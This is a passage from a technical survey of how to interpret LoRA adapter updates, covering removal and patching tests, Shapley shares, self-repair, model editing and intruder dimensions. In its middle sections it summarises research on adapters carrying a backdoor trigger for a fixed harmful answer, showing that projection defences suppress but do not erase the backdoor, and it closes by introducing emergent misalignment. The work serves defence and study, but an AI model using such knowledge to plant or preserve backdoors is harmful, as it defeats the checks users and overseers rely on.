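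The study's removal tests of the query, key and value updates do test the adapter's own weights. The value updates accounted for about 46% of the summed effect (44.3% to 47.7% across datasets), and the query and key updates for about 27% each. Because the 46% is a share of these three removal effects only, it can't be multiplied by the 41.6% from the ablation of attention outputs to get the value updates' share of the overall effect. If value updates were as important in the Llama models, Sun's group left out the most important attention weights when they excluded value matrices.

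### Where training an adapter helps

A removal test measures the effect of an update that training has already produced, and an activation test measures the effect of the signal that passes through a component. Neither measures what training only that component could achieve, although researchers often use these tests to decide which layers to fine-tune next.

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of activation patching with the benefit of training. They gave five models math problems with typos, scanning errors and similar noise. For the patching test, they took problems that a model solved only without the noise, replaced the activation at one layer with its value from the clean prompt, and counted how many answers became correct. They also trained rank-4 adapters on noisy problems, usually five layers at a time, and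 measured the change in accuracy. The adapters covered the query and value matrices or, in Phi-3.5, the nearest equivalents.

If patching showed where to train, adapters would help most in the layers with high recovery. The table gives the rank correlation across layers between recovery and how much adapters helped.

| Model | Correlation (95% interval) | Recovery when all layers are patched |
|---|---|---|
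| Phi-3.5 | +0.48 (−0.84 to 0.91) | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.64 (−0.76 to 0.09) | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.73 (−0.82 to −0.08) | at most 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.74 (0.26 to 0.92) | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.17 (p = 0.60) | 67% |

The last column is a check on the method, since patching every layer should restore nearly all the answers. Labiosa's group required at least 80%, and only Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B passed. The correlations for these two models have opposite signs, and both intervals include zero.

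The two intervals that exclude zero come from models that also have other problems. The learning rate was too high for Mistral, and retraining one of its adapters at a fifth of that rate turned a clear loss into a gain of 0.13 points. In Gemma, no adapter changed accuracy by more than 0.7 points, so there was hardly any benefit to correlate with the patching results. Neighbouring layers also behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. These results give no reason to expect patching to identify good layers for training, but they are too imprecise to show that it identifies bad ones.

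Labiosa and colleagues make the stronger claim that the layers flagged by their diagnostics are the most damaging places for an adapter. The accuracy results only partly support this. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, but adapters in layers 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 0.9 points, while one in layers 10 to 14 lowered it by 5.3. In Llama-3-8B, patching worked best at layer 1, but an adapter in layers 0 to 4 lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and one in layers 5 to 9 lowered it by 6.4. In Qwen2.5-7B, the flagged layers, 8 to 11, were the most damaging place, with a loss of 7.8 points, but two measurements on weights and gradients had flagged them, not patching.

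Adapters on the last layers did best in all three models, though the gains were only 0.2, 0.3 and 1.1 points. Adapters on every layer lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 13.6 points on noisy problems and by 8.1 to 14.1 on clean ones. The training seems to have harmed the models' math, perhaps because of the training solutions or the learning rate. The last layers may have looked best because an adapter there can harm accuracy the least. A training recipe that improved accuracy overall could produce a different ranking.

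The paper's explanation for the mismatch is still plausible. Patching supplies the exact clean activation for each prompt, whereas an adapter has to learn one correction that it applies to every input, including clean ones. A change in an early layer also affects everything after it. Adapters in early layers cause the most total disruption on clean inputs, but the total covers all later layers, and early adapters have more layers after them. Greater disruption correlated with worse accuracy in four models (−0.43 to −0.66), but with six adapter positions per model, none of these correlations is significant.

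An activation test helped to choose layers in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*. The study zeroed the modules of the base model one at a time, then trained adapters only in the layers where this had changed predictions most. With 12 of 36 layers, perplexity on Chinese instructions was 12.3, compared with 16.4 for randomly chosen layers, 14.1 for the first 12 and 15.0 for the last 12. With 28 layers, however, the first 28 did better than those chosen by the test (6.6 against 7.0), and training all 36 gave the lowest perplexity, 5.8.

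The two studies differ in what they patched and what they trained for. One looked for layers where clean activations repair mistakes on noisy prompts, and the other looked for layers that the model relies on in general. As might be expected, the second kind of importance is a better guide to learning a new task, but two studies are too few to establish a general rule.

Wang, He and Ling (2026), in *From Behavior to Geometry*, report another case in which localisation and training agreed. They trained adapters for word-sense disambiguation, such as deciding whether "bank" refers to money or a river. They concluded from causal tests and an analysis of the activations that LoRA had created new directions that separate the senses, mainly in the middle layers and at the tokens most important for the task. They then concentrated the adapter's capacity in those layers. With the same training budget,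 the new adapter did better both on text like the training data and on text from other domains. However, Wang, He and Ling also encouraged more varied ranks and adjusted the probabilities of the answer tokens, so the gain can't be credited to the choice of layers alone. Testing the same changes in another set of layers would help isolate the effect of that choice.

### What agreement and disagreement mean

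The table lists what to infer when both tests use the same prompts, score and tokens. "Activation effect" here means the effect of patching the base model's output into the adapted model.

| Weight effect | Activation effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large on removal and insertion | Large | The component's altered weights produce much of the change |
| None on removal or insertion | Large | The component passes on a change made earlier |
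| Large on removal, small on insertion | Large | The altered weights act on a change made earlier |
| Large on removal | Small | The own and inherited changes cancel |
| Small on removal and insertion | Small | The component doesn't matter, or another one compensates for its loss |

The MLPs in Qwen2.5-0.5B clearly only pass a change on. The middle-layer heads in the Llama models may do the same, or their altered weights may act on the signal from early neurons. Reverting only those heads' weights in the tuned model, including the key and value weights, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

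Activation patching can miss a weight update when a change in the module's input cancels its effect. Suppose a module's altered weights raise its output by 0.7 and its altered input lowers it by 0.7. The output is the same in the base and fine-tuned models, so patching it has no effect. Removing the module's update, however, lowers the output by 0.7 and may change the behaviour considerably. An experimenter who used activation patching to choose which updates to test would leave this one out.

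Both tests can also show an effect for the same module even when the effects differ in size. If a module's own update changes its output by 0.2 and the changes it inherits through its input add 1.5, both tests may show an effect, but most of what the activation test measures comes from other modules. To isolate the module's own change, one can patch in the output that its base weights give on the adapted input, at every token. This should have the same effect as removing the module's update, so comparing the two is a useful check on the code.

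If a new adapter trained in one layer learns the behaviour, but removing the original update from that layer had no effect, the model can learn the behaviour there even though the original adapter didn't rely on that layer. If removal has a large effect but a new adapter confined to the same layer fails to learn the behaviour, the original update may have depended on updates elsewhere. A poor learning rate could also cause this failure, as it did in Mistral, so it is worth trying several before attributing the failure to the layer.

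## Why can a measured weight effect mislead?

A correctly run removal test can still lead to a wrong conclusion because it measures a component's effect with the rest of the adapter in one particular state. It also counts every change in the score that the removal causes, including changes unrelated to the behaviour.

### Interaction between components

Removal and insertion disagree most when components act as AND or OR gates. Most real components fall somewhere between these two extremes, so it helps to measure how strongly two components depend on each other. The table gives invented scores for two adapters with two components each.

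| Components switched on | Adapter X | Adapter Y |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Component 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Component 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In adapter X, removing component 1 lowers the score by 0.50 and removing component 2 lowers it by 0.55. These losses add up to 1.05, although the whole adapter adds only 0.60. Insertion gives the opposite impression, because component 1 adds just 0.05 to the base model and component 2 adds 0.10. The difference is the interaction:

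m(both) − m(1) − m(2) + m(base) = 0.65 − 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45

With two components, the interaction always equals the removal effect of either component minus its insertion effect. In adapter Y, the interaction is −0.50. Removing either component has an effect of only 0.05, although either one produces nearly the full effect by itself.

Part of an interaction can come from the scale used for the score. Suppose the scores are probabilities of a single token. The full adapter X would score 0.20 if its two effects added up as probabilities, and 0.27 if they added up as log-odds. The actual score of 0.65 is far above both, so the components do depend on each other. A smaller interaction could disappear if the scale changed.

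The 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B form 325 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss a behaviour that needs three updates at once, or one that appears only after enough neurons have changed together. But small individual effects don't prove that components interact. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) traced how a model updates an internal record of its current state in two tasks. In one, ablating a single attention connection removed 94% of the studied effect. In the other, ablating any single component removed at most 24%, but ablating a route of four connections removed 68.7%. Four connections that each removed about 17% would give the same total without interacting.

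### Shapley shares

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, turn such measurements into one share per component. Imagine switching the components on one at a time, starting from the base model, and crediting each with the change in score when it joins. A component's share is its average credit over all possible orders. For a component c out of n, this is

φ_c = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [m(S and c) − m(S)]

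where S runs over every set of components that leaves out c, |S| is the number of components in it, and m(S) is the score with only those components on.

In adapter X, component 1 adds 0.05 to the effect if it is included first and 0.50 if it is included second, so its share is the average, 0.275. Component 2 adds 0.10 if first and 0.55 if second, so its share is 0.325. The shares add up to the adapter's total effect of 0.60. In adapter Y, each component's share is 0.30.

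Computing exact shares requires scoring every combination of components. Two components have only four combinations, but 26 layers have about 67 million, which would take almost 128 years to measure at one minute each. Sampling 200 random orders instead requires 25 new measurements per order, or 5,000 in total, which would take about three and a half days. If a layer's credit has a standard deviation of 0.1 across orders, the standard error of its estimated share is about 0.007.

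The gradient integral described earlier takes even less compute. It gives exactly the Shapley shares if m is linear in each factor λ_c with the others fixed. The gates meet this condition, but a real model might not.

Shapley shares divide the credit for a score without describing how the components produce it. A third adapter whose components independently add 0.275 and 0.325 would have the same shares as adapter X, but removing its component 1 would lower the score by 0.275 instead of 0.50. Shares therefore can't replace the removal effect, which shows what a removal does, or the interaction, which shows whether the components cooperate. Shares for rank-one terms are also as arbitrary as the terms themselves. Shares are more useful for dividing a budget. *ShapLoRA* (2026), for example, uses an importance estimate inspired by Shapley values to allocate an adapter's rank.

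### Compensation by later layers

An update can also interact with parts of the model that fine-tuning never changed. If later layers partly make up for a missing update, removing it may hardly affect the score, even when the update contributes a lot to it when present.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. They also found that late MLP layers push down the model's most probable token. These findings surprised them because the models had been trained without dropout, and dropout would have given the layers a reason to develop backups.

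*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested for the same effect with single attention heads and general text. The study replaced a head's output with its output on other text, using the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. In several models, later components made up for some of the loss, but the compensation was noisy and its extent varied between heads. Part of the compensation came from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components.

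Neither study settled whether later components respond to the damage or had been opposing the ablated component all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on a true statement to their values on a matching false one, and vice versa. At each step they measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict.

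The contributions changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after damage would produce a bend. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. For 52 of these it was negative, meaning that they opposed the main neurons' signal, and did so less as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three points predicted the points in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

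This is fairly good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in this task. It doesn't rule out other smooth curves, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. They also studied only one kind of question at one answer token, and chose directions whose output weights pointed to words about truth or falsity. The ratio of opposing to supporting directions may be quite different elsewhere.

Removal and insertion tests of an adapter update can agree when a later component constantly opposes the update, but disagree when the update has a true backup. Suppose an update directly raises a logit by 2, and a later neuron that fine-tuning left unchanged lowers the logit by 0.6 for each unit of that rise. Both tests measure the net effect of 0.8, which is the update's correct total effect but understates its direct effect. Suppose instead that a second update raises the logit by 2 only when the first is off.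 Removing the first then has no effect, but inserting it into the base model raises the logit by 2.

An experimenter can measure compensation by removing the update twice on the same text. The first run holds the outputs of all later modules at their values from the full adapter. The second lets those modules recompute their outputs, which gives the total effect. The difference between the two results is the later modules' contribution.

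Ahmad and colleagues add that zeroing or averaging an activation changes its signal by a different amount on every prompt, which makes ablation studies hard to compare. Removal tests on adapters have the same problem, because they also change the module's output by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt.

### Hybrid models

Removing part of an adapter leaves some modules with fine-tuned weights and others with base weights. Training adjusted all the updates together and never included this combination. If the score drops, the removed update may have done something essential, or the remaining updates may work badly with inputs they never received in training.

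*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) reports a hybrid in which removing a direction from the adapter's weights made a behaviour more common. Fu and Gao studied adapters with a backdoor that triggers a fixed harmful answer. Their main adapter has rank 8 and covers 168 matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each matrix, they measured how adding a trigger to the prompt changed the adapter's output, found the direction in which this change varied most, and projected that direction out of B.

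Projecting it out in every layer eliminated the harmful answer. But projecting it out only in layers 0 to 7 raised the answer's frequency from 60.4% to 70.8%, and doing so only in layers 8 to 15 raised the frequency to 66.7%. On prompts without a trigger, these partial projections raised the frequency from 8.3% to 66.7%.

The hybrid gave the memorised answer even on prompts without a trigger. Fu and Gao think that the projection disrupted ordinary instruction following, which left the memorised answer as the model's default. The early updates might also have helped the model detect when no trigger was present. Someone looking only at prompts with a trigger would miss this result and might conclude that the early updates had been holding the backdoor back. The base model never gives the memorised answer without a trigger and the adapted model rarely does, so the hybrid's behaviour is a poor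 guide to what the early updates do in the intact adapter.

A score outside the range between the base and adapted models is therefore a warning sign. Lowering λ_c gradually also helps, because a score that jumps or reverses direction along the way is more likely to reflect a mismatch between the updates. Another check is to hold the component at zero and briefly train the remaining updates on the original data. If the behaviour returns quickly, it didn't strictly need the component. The base model should get the same amount of training for comparison, because the remaining updates might be learning the behaviour again.

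### Specific effects and general damage

A score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being tested. Suppose a program marks math answers by reading the number after the word "Answer". If one component makes the model write that word, removing the component lowers the score to zero but leaves the reasoning intact. Removing a component that keeps answers short could also lower the score, because the model might reach the length limit before it gives a number.

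Fu and Gao saw this kind of side effect when they applied their projection to a harmless adapter trained to answer briefly. The average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, about three-quarters of the way back to the base model's 141. But perplexity on a set of reference answers improved from 75.5 to 40.7, because the reference answers were long. Anyone using perplexity to check for damage would have concluded that the projection had helped.

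In another of their adapters, the format of ordinary answers was closely tied to the backdoor, and the projection reduced the share of answers in the right format from 100% to 86%. On 300 multiple-choice questions, a projected model scored 38.3%, close to the base model's 38.7%. This suggests that the projection did little harm to general ability, but a comparison with the base model can't show whether it removed something useful that the adapter had added.

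Differences in the size of a weight change can also be mistaken for differences in location. Projecting the backdoor direction out of the MLP matrices alone eliminated the harmful answer, while projecting it out of the attention matrices alone left it at 46.2%. But the MLP projection changed B by 16.2% and the attention projection by only 2.3%, so this is weaker evidence for the MLPs' role than it appears. When Fu and Gao made the changes equal in size, the figure was 30.4% for the MLPs and lower still, 12.5%, for the last eight layers.

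No single control can separate all these effects.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random update | Damage from the size of the change | Loss of a learned format or style |
| Unrelated tasks | Broad loss of ability | Damage limited to the target task's format |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | Incoherent output | Changes of style, which may even improve it |
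| Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers | Effects of format and length | Damage that appears only in longer generated text |
| Prompts in the same format that don't call for the behaviour | Effects of the shared format | Damage to abilities that only the target prompts need |

The last control is often the most useful for adapters. For an adapter that makes a model write flattering letters, it would mean checking that neutral letters stay the same.

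Another approach is to measure how selective an edit is. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) calculates how much of an edit's effect falls on the features it targets, then divides this by the result for random components, since components with larger norms produce stronger edits. A ratio of 1 means that editing the chosen components was no more selective than editing random ones. To correct for strength, the random components should have about the same norms as the chosen ones.

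However, damage to other tasks doesn't prove that the experimenter chose the wrong component. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes where knowledge is stored from how much structure it shares with knowledge meant to be kept. If two behaviours share the same directions, an edit in the right place can still harm both. In the main adapter that Fu and Gao tested, the main backdoor direction and the main direction for ordinary prompts had an average squared cosine of 0.55, compared with an expected 0.125 for two random directions in an eight-dimensional space.

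### Suppression and erasure

Even when a removal is specific and eliminates a behaviour, much of what produced the behaviour may remain in the weights. Fu and Gao's full projection appeared to remove the backdoor. It reduced the rate of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0% on 240 test prompts, and from 70.3% to 0% on 1,000 prompts based on instructions they hadn't used to find the directions.

They then merged the edited adapter into the model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five examples of the backdoor. The table shows how often the harmful answer appeared after one and two epochs (passes through the five examples).

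| Starting model | Before training | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction projected out | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Six directions projected out of both A and B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |
| Whole update set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.266 |
| Base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Harmless adapter | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

The base model had never had the backdoor, but it also learned it within two epochs. The backdoor's rapid return in the edited model is therefore evidence of a residue only because the base model took longer. After one epoch, the backdoor rate was 100% in the edited model and 0% in the base model, a large difference even though these rates come from only 12 prompts. The edited model's much lower initial loss is also evidence of a residue.

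The likely explanation is that removing one direction per matrix was not enough. After the projection, the adapter's output still differed between prompts with and without a trigger by 58% of the original amount. As the researchers projected out more directions, this difference fell to 12%, and the rate after one epoch fell from 100% to 0%.

Two controls suggest that the directions remaining in the update matter more than its size. Adding random noise to the original backdoored adapter more than doubled its norm, but the harmful answer still appeared in 100% of tests after one epoch. Randomly rotating the adapter's directions kept its norm the same and reduced the rate to 0%. The researchers also reproduced the defence proposed in *LoRA-Patch*, which suppressed the backdoor at first, but the harmful answer rate reached 100% after one epoch.

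Setting the whole update to zero restores the base model, which erases what the adapter added. As expected, this left no measurable head start in relearning the behaviour. Removing one component may not erase the behaviour, even if the score falls to its base level, because the other components may preserve most of what the model needs to relearn it.

The method also failed in one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, where projecting out one direction per matrix lowered the rate only from 17.5% to 16.2%. The backdoor there seems to be spread across all eight ranks, which resembles the redundancy in adapter Y. Scaling down the whole adapter worked better. On the trigger used in training, the harmful answer appeared in 91.7% of tests at 0.7 of full strength, 25% at 0.5 and 0% at 0.3.

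As a remedy, Fu and Gao propose removing six directions from both A and B, then filling the freed rank with directions from a harmless adapter. On 50 prompts, this reduced the rate after two epochs to 43%. But every model in their main comparison, including the base model, reached 100% by the third epoch. The added directions make the backdoor slower to learn, which is useful for defence but is not the same as erasing more of it.

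### Does locating a behaviour show where to edit it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best in the part of a model that a test identifies as producing a behaviour. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, predicts correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name, restored the clean MLP activations in a few layers at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix.

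At layer 6, the usual layer for a ROME edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the mismatch, because ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects failure in the last layer. But other editing methods and measures of success gave similar results. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts. Tracing helped most when they edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which is close to what tracing measures. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

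They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have contributed. A successful edit would then show that the layer can control the answer, but not that the original fact was stored there.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with rank-one LoRA updates. Earlier researchers had picked 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B because their activations best distinguished true from false answers. Adding fixed vectors at these heads made the model more truthful, while adding them at random heads often had no noticeable effect. This seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

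The difference largely disappeared when the edits were trained. Updates at 16 random heads were often as good as updates at the chosen heads, and about as good as an update to every layer's output matrix. Of 24 random heads tried one at a time, five matched the full update, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, if several unrelated heads can each produce the behaviour, success at any one of them is weak evidence of where the model normally produces it.

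Some later research is more favourable to localisation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that methods such as causal tracing find the wrong components to edit. They tend to select components that extract a fact for the output, and a model may have other ways to extract it. Editing the MLPs that look up the fact should therefore be more robust. *CLUE* (2025) reports that methods which first locate knowledge preserve a model's other abilities much better than methods based on ordinary fine-tuning, but the two groups differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of localisation.

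It's hard to settle the question in an ordinary model because nobody knows where the knowledge is. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the personal details of six groups of invented people. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then applied several methods for removing the details of three groups and checked which weights had changed.

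Precision here is the probability that a weight from the right set changes more than a weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515 but suppressed the addresses almost as well as a simple method that had access to the right weights. The simple method scored 0.915, as expected, because it could change only those weights. More importantly, the model it produced leaked the fewest addresses after further fine-tuning on other people's details. For phone numbers and other numerical details, the two methods resisted this fine-tuning equally well.

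These results suggest that the right location matters less for changing a model's answers than for making the change last. But the simple method also changed far fewer weights than an unrestricted one would. Restricting it to a random set of weights of the same size would show how much of the benefit came from the location. Boglioni and colleagues also note that knowledge in ordinary models may not be confined to a small set of weights.

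A good location doesn't guarantee a successful edit either. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps. Causal tracing identified the same early-to-middle MLPs in both kinds of model, and edits worked best in roughly the same layers. But for answers of more than one token, editing got much worse in the diffusion models. The method had optimised the edit for a fully masked answer, but a diffusion model also has to continue from partly filled ones. Including those intermediate states in the optimisation restored much of the performance without changing where the edit was made.

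Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, compared localised and ordinary LoRA training. They studied small simulated tasks where a model often asked the user to clarify an already clear request. In five model families, changing the activation along one direction at a particular depth turned 72% to 100% of these unnecessary questions into correct actions. Changing it along random directions affected at most one case in 74.

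They then trained one LoRA only in the layers that this test had identified and compared it with ordinary training on the same corrections. The localised adapter was reliably better in only one family, Qwen2.5-3B. Ordinary training was better in three, and the results for the fifth varied between seeds. Zavattari and colleagues had written down a geometric rule to predict which approach would work in a new model, but both that rule and a revised version failed. Only these five families out of 13 met the study's conditions, so the proportions may not hold more widely. The activation test had a clear result in all five, but in most of them it didn't show where to train the adapter.

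## Do findings about one adapter hold for other adapters and for full fine-tuning?

Many weight updates can fit the same training examples about equally well. The random seed, the rank, the learning rate and the choice of matrices to adapt all affect which one training finds. A removal test shows how the adapter it was run on works, but another adapter trained on the same data might behave the same way while relying on different layers.

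### Seeds and learning rates

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained rank-32 adapters for the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B on math solutions written by a larger model. When they changed only the seed, the cosine similarity between the two weight updates was 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. The strongest output direction in each matrix was still almost the same for both seeds, with an average cosine of 0.99, but the input directions differed, with a cosine of 0.07.

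Two adapters can change a model's output in similar ways even when their weight updates are very different. For example, the rank-one updates ba₁ᵀ and ba₂ᵀ both change the output along b, but their cosine is zero if a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular. Each seed gives A different random starting values, and training may not move A far from them. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), 15 adapters were trained with different seeds to predict brain activity. Their updates had a cosine of only 0.026 with one another, but the changes they made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The study therefore recommends comparing adapters by their activations instead of their weights.

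An output direction found in one adapter is therefore more likely to reappear in another than an input direction is. Nikolich's group also found that averaging the two seeds' updates barely raised the loss, so the two solutions are compatible. But neither study removed any components, so it is unclear whether the same layers would matter in each adapter.

Using the same seed for every adapter can make different training methods look more alike than they are. Nikolich's group found a cosine similarity of 0.996 between updates trained with two different losses from the same seed, far higher than the similarity between updates trained with the same loss from two different seeds.

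Raising the learning rate tenfold roughly tripled the size of the update and changed its direction (the cosine with the original update was about 0.55). Training at a higher rate is therefore not equivalent to scaling the adapter by λ. A poorly chosen rate can also create an apparent difference between methods. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, 10 of 15 LoRA runs on one model scored below the worst full fine-tuning run when the learning rates were set in advance. When rates were selected separately for each method, every LoRA run scored within one percentage point of the median score for full fine-tuning.

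### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can also change the weights in different ways when they do equally well on the task. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, compared the singular vectors of the original matrix W with those of the fine-tuned matrix W + ΔW. Most strong singular vectors of a fine-tuned matrix closely resemble one of the originals. An intruder dimension is a strong singular vector y that resembles none of them:

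maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

Here xᵢ runs over all the singular vectors of W, and ε is a threshold such as 0.5. A vector can have a low cosine with every direction in a complete set if it is spread over many of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the directions has a cosine of 1/64 with each.

Shuttleworth's group studied RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks and LLaMA2-7B on math and code. Among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix, LoRA produced many intruders and full fine-tuning almost none. In LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter for math had none. But when the group looked beyond the strongest vectors in the code models, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders.

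To test what intruders do, they rescaled the strongest one in each matrix:

W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 0 removes the intruder. This differs from removing a singular term of the adapter, because u, v and σ come from the decomposition of W + ΔW and can include some of the base weights. The table shows the percentage change in task accuracy, then the percentage change in forgetting, which is how much fine-tuning increased the loss on pretraining text.

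| Model and task | Rank | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | −0.6 / −11.0 | −8.3 / −14.5 |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 8 | −0.2 / −14.5 | −1.9 / −23.1 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0 / −33.2 | −1.6 / −50.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, math | 16 | −2.7 / −28.2 | −15.0 / −46.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, math | 256 | +0.5 / −15.5 | −0.1 / −33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −0.1 / −13.2 | −1.6 / −37.5 |

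Slightly weakening the intruders reduced forgetting with little loss of task accuracy. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that intruders cause forgetting and that the task doesn't require them at full strength. The second conclusion holds less well at low ranks, where weakening the intruders further sometimes lowered accuracy considerably. In the rank-one entailment adapter, setting λ = 0.1 lowered accuracy by 18.7%, so that adapter's performance on the task depends partly on its intruders.

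As a control, the group weakened an original singular vector of similar strength. This increased forgetting, so weakening any strong direction isn't enough to help. But weakening the whole adapter should also reduce forgetting, because it moves the model back towards the base model. A comparison with uniform scaling would show how much of the benefit is specific to intruders.

The number of intruders was nearly the same across five seeds, even though individual directions can differ greatly between seeds. It depended much more on other settings, such as the learning rate, where higher values produced more intruders and more forgetting. Keeping α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank produced intruders even at high ranks, with similar task accuracy but more forgetting. More training data produced more intruders at rank 8, but at rank 1 their number levelled off.

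The location of intruders also varies. *VeFA* (2025) counted them in a larger RoBERTa model and found similar numbers in the query and value matrices, but which matrix had more depended on the layer. The layers with the most intruders did not always have the strongest ones.

In experiments by Shuttleworth's group, full fine-tuning usually caused more forgetting than LoRA, even though the fully fine-tuned models had almost no strong intruders. Intruders may therefore explain some of the forgetting in LoRA models, but fully fine-tuned models must forget mainly for other reasons.

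### Predicting when intruders appear

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, try to predict how strong an adapter must be to produce an intruder. They treat its strongest singular term as a rank-one update in a random direction. For a square weight matrix with p singular values σᵢ, the critical strength is

θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = (1/p) Σᵢ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z is slightly larger than the largest singular value, σ₁. Dividing θ by the largest singular value of the adapter's update gives the factor by which one must scale the adapter for an intruder to appear. A factor below 1 means that the trained adapter should already have one.

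They tested this on 18 adapters of rank 16 or 256 for seven base models. For each of 9,840 adapted matrices, they tried 25 adapter strengths and recorded the first that produced an intruder. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the observed one for 82.2% of matrices (95% interval 78.5% to 86.2%), and the rank correlation between the two was 0.66.

A factor of two is a generous margin here, since giving every matrix in an adapter the median observed threshold met it 83% of the time, though that method requires the measurements the formula is meant to replace. A simpler rule from Shuttleworth's group, which uses σ₁ as the critical strength, was within a factor of two less often than the formula (71%) but ranked the matrices slightly better (0.72). Moving z from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ also typically changed the formula's predicted threshold by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the five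 standard language models.

The formula did better at separating matrices with an intruder at the adapter's trained strength from those without one. Given a random matrix of each kind, it ranks them correctly about 89% of the time. Xie and Alanwar also averaged two versions of the formula, a combination they chose after seeing their own results. On six adapters trained by other people, this average was within a factor of two for 99.7% of matrices, which is much stronger evidence.

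Differences between base models matter most when generalising from one adapter. At rank 256 and with the same training recipe, intruders appeared in none of the matrices in OLMo-2-7B, 8% to 17% of those in the Qwen and Llama models, and 91% of those in Mistral 7B. Halving the learning rate for Mistral reduced the share of its matrices with intruders to 27%. In two fully fine-tuned models, the update was spread over hundreds of directions, and the strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the critical strength.

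Xie and Alanwar also tested whether the matrices past their threshold cause more forgetting. They strengthened the updates in only those matrices or only the others, with the same total Frobenius norm. In Mistral, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the matrices past the threshold, and to 39 when they strengthened the others. They describe this as a 240-fold difference, but the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, rose by about 7.6 nats versus 2.1. In the Qwen and Llama models, strengthening the matrices past the threshold had only about 1.5 times as large an effect on perplexity as strengthening the others.

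Limiting the strength of each matrix's update according to the formula reduced Mistral's forgetting by 62%. Scaling down the whole adapter uniformly by a matched amount worked about equally well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from weakening the adapter overall. The earlier rescaling experiment lacked this kind of control.

### Misalignment under LoRA and full fine-tuning

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can also affect the behaviour being studied. Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behaviour after training on narrow harmful examples. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

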